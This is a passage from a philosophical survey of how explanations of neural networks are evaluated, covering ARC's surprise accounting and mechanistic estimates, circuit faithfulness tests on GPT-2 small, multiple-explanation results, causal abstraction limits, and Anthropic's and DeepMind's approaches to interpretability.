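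Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each of which can be true or false. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all of them. If each output could equally well have been FALSE, the outputs together carry 256 bits of surprise.

The last gate in the circuit is an OR gate, which gives TRUE if at least one of its two input signals is TRUE. With random signals, this happens three times in four. Noting that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

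The circuit also has a top half and a bottom half that use the same eight inputs. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a regular pattern, which takes 15 more bits to state and hardly helps by itself. But wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes another 7 bits to state. Together, the two patterns mean that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and the OR gate that joins them must give TRUE.

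| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Here, a longer explanation is worth having if it removes more surprise than it adds. An explanation can also be finished. Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then making the bottom half its opposite, so barring a coincidence there was no further pattern to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

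An explanation that is complete in this sense can leave out most of the system. The 23 bits don't specify which gates in the top half are ANDs, although every trace of the circuit would include them. A complete explanation can also be very long. If a network has memorised a set of facts, and no other account has a lower total, ARC counts a table of the facts as good enough. Lillicrap and Kording's balloons would then have a complete explanation after all.

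However, the score depends on how we count. Saying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit because we assumed that AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. The same explanation could need far fewer bits with a different set of basic patterns, which might include "two halves that are opposites". The eight questions about the car crash had the same weakness. In the online discussion of the post, someone working on these arguments described much of the accounting as still "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

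### Estimates in place of proofs

By January 2026 ARC had a more definite view of what it wants an explanation for. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a trained model as a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss, the error score that training reduces. A mechanistic estimate is calculated from the model's structure, not by simply trying inputs and averaging the results. ARC still uses surprise accounting to judge whether the understanding is full, but in practice it looks at how accurate the estimate is.

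*AlgZoo* includes three networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They have 10, 32 and 432 parameters. The 32-parameter network was the largest model that ARC more or less completely understood. ARC could not fully understand the 432-parameter network, which handles lists of ten numbers. Yet a trace of that network contains only about 6,000 operations, because it uses most of its weights once for each number in the list. A person could read the whole trace in under two hours, so length is evidently not the only problem with traces.

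In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC set out its wider aim of doing better than random sampling. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But if we know the model works this way, we can estimate the probability of each condition from about 3 million samples and multiply the three probabilities. ARC conjectures that, in general, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as random sampling if it is given suitable advice about the model's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

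On this approach the advice serves as the explanation, and it doesn't have to help anyone understand the network. It may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to follow. ARC's view is therefore very different from that of Lillicrap and Kording, who started from the problem of descriptions nobody can grasp, and close to that of Hempel, who held that an explanation need not satisfy anyone in particular.

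*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that ARC's standard for explanations depends on prior judgements about what is worth explaining. Any search for explanations has limited computing power, so a measure of their quality should reflect how important it is to explain each thing, and nobody knows how to set those priorities. A later reply is that ARC's plan no longer seems to need such priorities, because ARC now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget.

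The reply may remove the need to divide up effort within an explanation, but someone still has to choose which quantity to estimate. In the model with the three conditions, all three coincide only once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so an account could leave them out and still predict the model's average loss almost perfectly. It would be a nearly complete explanation of how well the model usually does, but it would not help anyone who wanted to know about the catastrophe.

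## How partial explanations of AI models are judged

Researchers often explain one kind of behaviour in a language model by picking out a small set of components, called a circuit, that they claim produces it. They seldom give a full trace or a proof. They usually test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### Testing a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* with GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It almost always scores the right name higher than the wrong one. The average gap is 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

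Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Some of the 26 detect that "John" occurs twice. Others steer a third group, the "name movers", away from the repeated name, so that they copy the other name.

Setting a head's output to zero is a crude way to disable it, because later components may rely on its usual output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as that a name comes next, but loses information about which name occurs twice.

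Let F(M) be the average gap between the two names' scores in the whole model, and F(C) the gap when every head outside circuit C is disabled. C∖K is the circuit without the components in K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness:* for every set K of components in C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. If we damage the circuit and the model in the same way, they still behave alike.
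- *Minimality:* for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each component matters, at least when certain others are missing.

Completeness is required because models can contain redundant parts. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, A and B, and either can do the task alone. A is then faithful by itself but incomplete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds using B. GPT-2 small has redundant parts of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Judged only by what would have happened without them, the name movers hardly made a difference, even though they copied the name.

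The circuit did well on faithfulness. Its performance differed from the model's by 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Every head had some effect, though for a few it was only about 1 per cent of the original gap. The circuit did worse on completeness. Removing heads at random, or a whole group at a time, produced little difference between the circuit and the model, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal produced a difference as large as 3.09. A simpler circuit, which left out the spare name movers and some heads that work against the right name, had a faithfulness difference of only 0.1, so it would be the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone.

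All three formulas compare the circuit with the behaviour of the intact or damaged model, and none refers to a complete explanation. The whole model would score perfectly on the first two. A circuit could also pass all three with a completely mistaken account of what each head does, so Wang and colleagues had to study the heads' roles in separate experiments.

### What the scores depend on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers make in a test of this kind, including whether to disable whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which words to do so. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Small changes in method often changed the scores substantially, and Miller and colleagues conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

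Some of these choices determine what the circuit is supposed to explain. The average over sentences with three unrelated names still carries the information that a name comes next. The circuit is therefore tested as an explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not of why it expects a name at all. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49 per cent, so about half goes to other continuations, which the test does not cover. Van Fraassen would say that the researchers had chosen a contrast class.

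Later studies often score faithfulness on a scale. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) calculates it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b is the model's performance on normal sentences and b′ is its performance on sentences altered to remove the answer. If m is 2.7, b is 3.5 and b′ is −0.5, the circuit scores 3.2/4, or 0.8. The paper divides GPT-2 small into 158 components with 32,491 connections, and notes that larger circuits are generally more faithful but harder to interpret.

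The size a circuit needs to be depends on the faithfulness score we require. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinarily trained model with a more robust one that had adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to mislead the model. The table gives the number of connections at which a circuit for the indirect-object task first reached each level of faithfulness.

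| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70 per cent and by far the larger one at 95 per cent. The paper doesn't count anything below 85 per cent as a circuit. This is a reasonable decision about how good an explanation has to be, but nothing in the model determines that threshold.

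A circuit can also depend on the sentences used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each limited to 5 per cent of the model's connections. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.28 on passive versions of them. A circuit found on a variant with filler scored higher on the ordinary sentences, at 0.33. The method may work badly at this size, or "identifying the indirect object" may be our name for several tasks that the model performs in different ways.

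By 2025 researchers had begun to replace such one-off tests with shared benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is one such benchmark, with four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task, and the other tests methods for locating a particular variable in the model's activity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on *MIB* that scored circuit-finding methods by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

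This avoids choosing a single size, but the average hides a disagreement about whether short or accurate explanations are better. Suppose one method's circuits score 0.8 at each of three increasing sizes, while another's score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. If the sizes count equally, both methods average 0.8, but someone who wants a short explanation will prefer the first method, and someone who wants an accurate one will prefer the second. The benchmark makes methods easier to compare, and its standard, like that of the earlier tests, is the model's behaviour.

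### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If several incompatible explanations get a perfect score on the same test, we can't use that test to determine which is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

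Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted the unit's activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. XOR can be written as "x or y, but not both", as "x without y, or y without x", or as many longer formulas. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible with one another, because they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

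The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

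*Evaluating Explanations* reports a similar case outside this experiment. Two research teams studied how networks learn multiplication in mathematical groups, and their explanations of the same model both appeared valid but described inconsistent mechanisms.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The search that starts from algorithms relies on causal abstraction. On this view, an algorithm correctly describes a network if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. Finding that some information is present in the network is not enough. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment we might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything.

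Researchers test a translation by swapping values between inputs. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. We run the network on an input where both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". Then we replace the part of its activity that supposedly records whether the first pair matches with the same part from an input whose first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm is right, the answer changes to "no". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true.

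Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if we allow any reversible translation, however complicated. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is endless;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
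- the network gives the right answers.

Given these assumptions, *every* algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly. If no layer loses information, each input produces a different internal state. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore recover the input from the state and make each swap give the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues then tried it. With linear translations, which only form weighted sums of the units' activity, two algorithms for the matching task fitted the network's early layers much better than its third, but this difference vanished with non-linear translations. A researcher's answer to where the network makes the comparison therefore depends on which translations are allowed. The most complicated translations reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random weights, which hadn't learned anything.

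They also tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Non-linear translations reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights and succeeded, with lower accuracy, on the two smallest models after training, neither of which learned the task.

However, the theorem shows only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data. One of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried on the matching task stayed at around 50 per cent even with non-linear translations, apparently because the translations weren't powerful enough.

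### No single ideal, or weak tests?

The results for random networks suggest that the tests are weak. A language model that has learned nothing has no algorithm for picking out indirect objects, so any algorithm the test finds must come from the translation.

The XOR results are harder to interpret, because those networks did learn the task. An even smaller network helps here. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1. One unit calculates x + y, another calculates max(0, x + y − 1), and the output is the first result minus twice the second. This gives 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. We can describe the first unit as counting the ones, or as an OR gate, since it gives zero only when both inputs are 0. The second unit is an AND gate, so if we describe the first as an OR gate, the network computes "x or y, but not both".

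Suppose we run the network on x = y = 1 but give the first unit the value it would have if only y were 1, so that its value falls from 2 to 1. An OR gate would be "true" in both cases, so under the OR description the output should not change. It changes from 0 to −1. The OR description still passes if we count only outputs above one half as "true", because the answer is "false" both times, and it passes for every other swap too. Only the counting description passes if we compare exact outputs.

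So part of the disagreement comes from tests that look only at the final classification. The two descriptions also conflict less than they seem to. "OR" is a rougher description of the count, and someone who knows the count can work out the OR. Both could belong to Railton's ideal explanatory text, and neither gives a reason to doubt the network's weights or the numbers it calculates.

But a stricter test won't give us a single best short explanation. If we insist on matching every number, we end up with the trace. To stop earlier, we have to decide how much precision we need or which translations to allow. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would settle the choice, since it seems odd to reject a quite different explanation for having one more component. They also mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different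 basic quantities but make the same predictions.

Allowing only linear translations keeps explanations simple, but it also reflects how networks work. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can use information that a linear translation finds without decoding it first. But according to Sutter and colleagues, there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements in locating variables with non-linear methods. A higher score alone doesn't show whether such a method has found information that linear methods miss or has done part of the network's computation itself.

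These results make it doubtful that a neural network has a single correct short explanation, though they don't rule out a complete one.

### Explanations in the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a complete explanation against which partial ones can be judged. They hold that a network that handles new inputs well contains what they call an *ur-explanation*, the idealized explanation of its behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. They adopt Salmon's ontic conception and require explanations of networks to refer to real parts of the model.

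Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Putnam's argument for believing scientific theories. Putnam argued that science makes so many successful predictions that it would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new inputs would likewise be a miracle if its internal structures didn't correspond to anything in the world. By the same reasoning, they say, it would be a miracle if a researcher's explanation successfully predicted the network's activity layer by layer but didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

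The first step is plausible for networks that do more than memorise, but the second is weaker. The networks that Méloux and colleagues studied have thousands of explanations that each fit the activity of the units they cover, and these can't all match one ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument supports only the claim that some structure exists. The XOR network has a structure too, and we could describe it in at least two ways.

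The same paper says that the ideal explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it. It quotes Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision and, following a suggestion by Nora Belrose, adds that we also have to choose how to measure precision. The circuits that grew from 1,000 connections to 16,000 are a good example. The two claims are consistent if "ideal" means the best explanation *for someone* and the ur-explanation is a fixed target for everyone. But then how good an explanation is can't depend only on how well it matches the target.

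### Ranking explanations by their virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* therefore assesses explanations in two stages. An explanation is *valid* if it concerns the model itself, refers to real parts of it, gives a step-by-step causal account and makes testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rank valid explanations by virtues drawn from several philosophers of science, and regard three as most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data the explanation wasn't built to fit) and being hard to vary.

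An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase log(accuracy) − complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, an extra clause that improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 5 bits to state lowers the result by 2 bits, so we should leave it out. The definition compares an explanation only with slightly different ones, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary.

By these standards, circuits do well on accuracy and testability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask how it relates to others. The full trace is valid and perfectly accurate, but it isn't simple, makes no new predictions and is easy to vary, since slightly changing one weight usually doesn't noticeably affect performance.

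The two papers are compatible if the virtues are signs that an explanation matches the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say something close to this when they call the virtues indicators of truth. This view works quite well for fruitfulness, because an explanation that predicts unexpected behaviour probably gets something right about the model.

The idea that explanatory virtues indicate truth works less well for simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks memorise answers or rely on unreliable rules of thumb. The simpler of two explanations of such a network may well be less faithful. Their treatment of the trace is a bigger problem. An explanatorily faithful account has to match the model's activity at every layer, and the trace is that activity. If the virtues only indicated truth, they would be unnecessary for judging the trace, and nothing could rank above it. Yet Ayonrinde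 and Jaburi rank it low, mainly for its complexity, so they must also value simplicity for its own sake.

They could reply that the ur-explanation consists of learned structure, which is hard to find among the billions of numbers in the trace. But they define structure as whatever allows a shorter description of what we observe. The preference for short descriptions therefore helps determine what the ur-explanation contains, so we can't use the ur-explanation to justify that preference. Kitcher and Strevens faced the same difficulty, because they too needed a virtue to define their ideal explanation.

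### Explanations that mark their own gaps

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic take a more practical approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute for part of a language model to reproduce that part's output using features, many of which people can interpret, such as one that represents Texas. They then draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, which shows how the active features influence one another and the model's next word.

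The substitute never reproduces the model exactly, so the graph includes *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the features do not account for. With these added, the calculation gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. The researchers can then estimate how much of the influence on the output comes from features and how much from errors. If 30 per cent comes from error nodes, for example, that is the unexplained share, and the graph shows where it enters.

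A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traces how a model answers a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain why the attention heads attend to particular earlier words, and the error nodes don't cover this gap.

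Of these methods, this one comes closest to measuring a partial explanation against a complete one, which here is the trace of one output. But the error nodes measure only the model's activity that the substitute fails to reproduce, so a feature with a misleading label adds nothing to the error. The size of the error also depends on which features the substitute has learned, much as the score of an explanation of a car crash depended on the list of questions.

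### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose judging interpretability research mainly by its usefulness. They want researchers to choose tasks that stand in for real problems, such as detecting harmful behaviour, and to check whether their methods beat simpler ones. The team was wary of methods that merely looked insightful partly because of its own earlier work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a list of features, with only a few active at a time. Earlier in 2025, the team had found that detectors of harmful requests did worse when they used these features than when they used the activity directly.

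An explanation, like a method, can be tested by its usefulness. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, it should make mistakes when both do. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives the milk away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was only 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for their account, though they admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

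Success at a task doesn't always require an explanation. A detector can pick out harmful requests without showing why the model responds to them as it does. An explanation can even be wrong about the normal mechanism and still help people control the model. Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute in which critics said that some interventions may work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, so explanations based on them misdescribe the model. Defenders answered that people can still use these explanations to predict and control its behaviour. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants control, but someone who needs to know when the control will fail has a reason to care which pathway the model normally uses.

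*Evaluating Explanations* counts practical usefulness as one kind of fruitfulness. This seems better than making usefulness the only standard, because usefulness on one task may not carry over to another. But researchers can apply the DeepMind proposal without first agreeing on what a complete explanation would contain.

### Which parts should an explanation name?

All these methods need a list of parts. Many researchers have thought that the obvious candidates, the network's units (neurons), are unsuitable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the standard reason, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They instead define a feature as a *direction* in the network's activity, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. Rabiza similarly says that individual neurons are often inadequate as units of explanation.

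In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons for locating variables, but a method that searched for directions corresponding to a known variable did better than both.

Sutter and colleagues distinguish three views of where a network stores information: in individual neurons, in directions, or in non-linear patterns. Most of the evidence for the first view is indirect, such as unusually large activity in particular neurons. But in 2015, Andrej Karpathy showed that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. The second view is consistent with this, because a single neuron is a direction in which every other neuron has a weight of zero. Finding some neurons of this kind therefore doesn't show that every concept has its own neuron.

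There is also a reason to treat neurons as special, which is that a network applies its fixed rule to each neuron separately and not to arbitrary combinations of them. But the next layer uses weighted sums of many neurons, which is a reason to treat directions as special too. A complete record of the network's activity gives no reason to prefer either, because anyone who has the values of all the neurons can calculate the value along any direction. Researchers can still find out whether neurons or directions allow shorter descriptions and more reliable predictions, and the answer may well differ between concepts.
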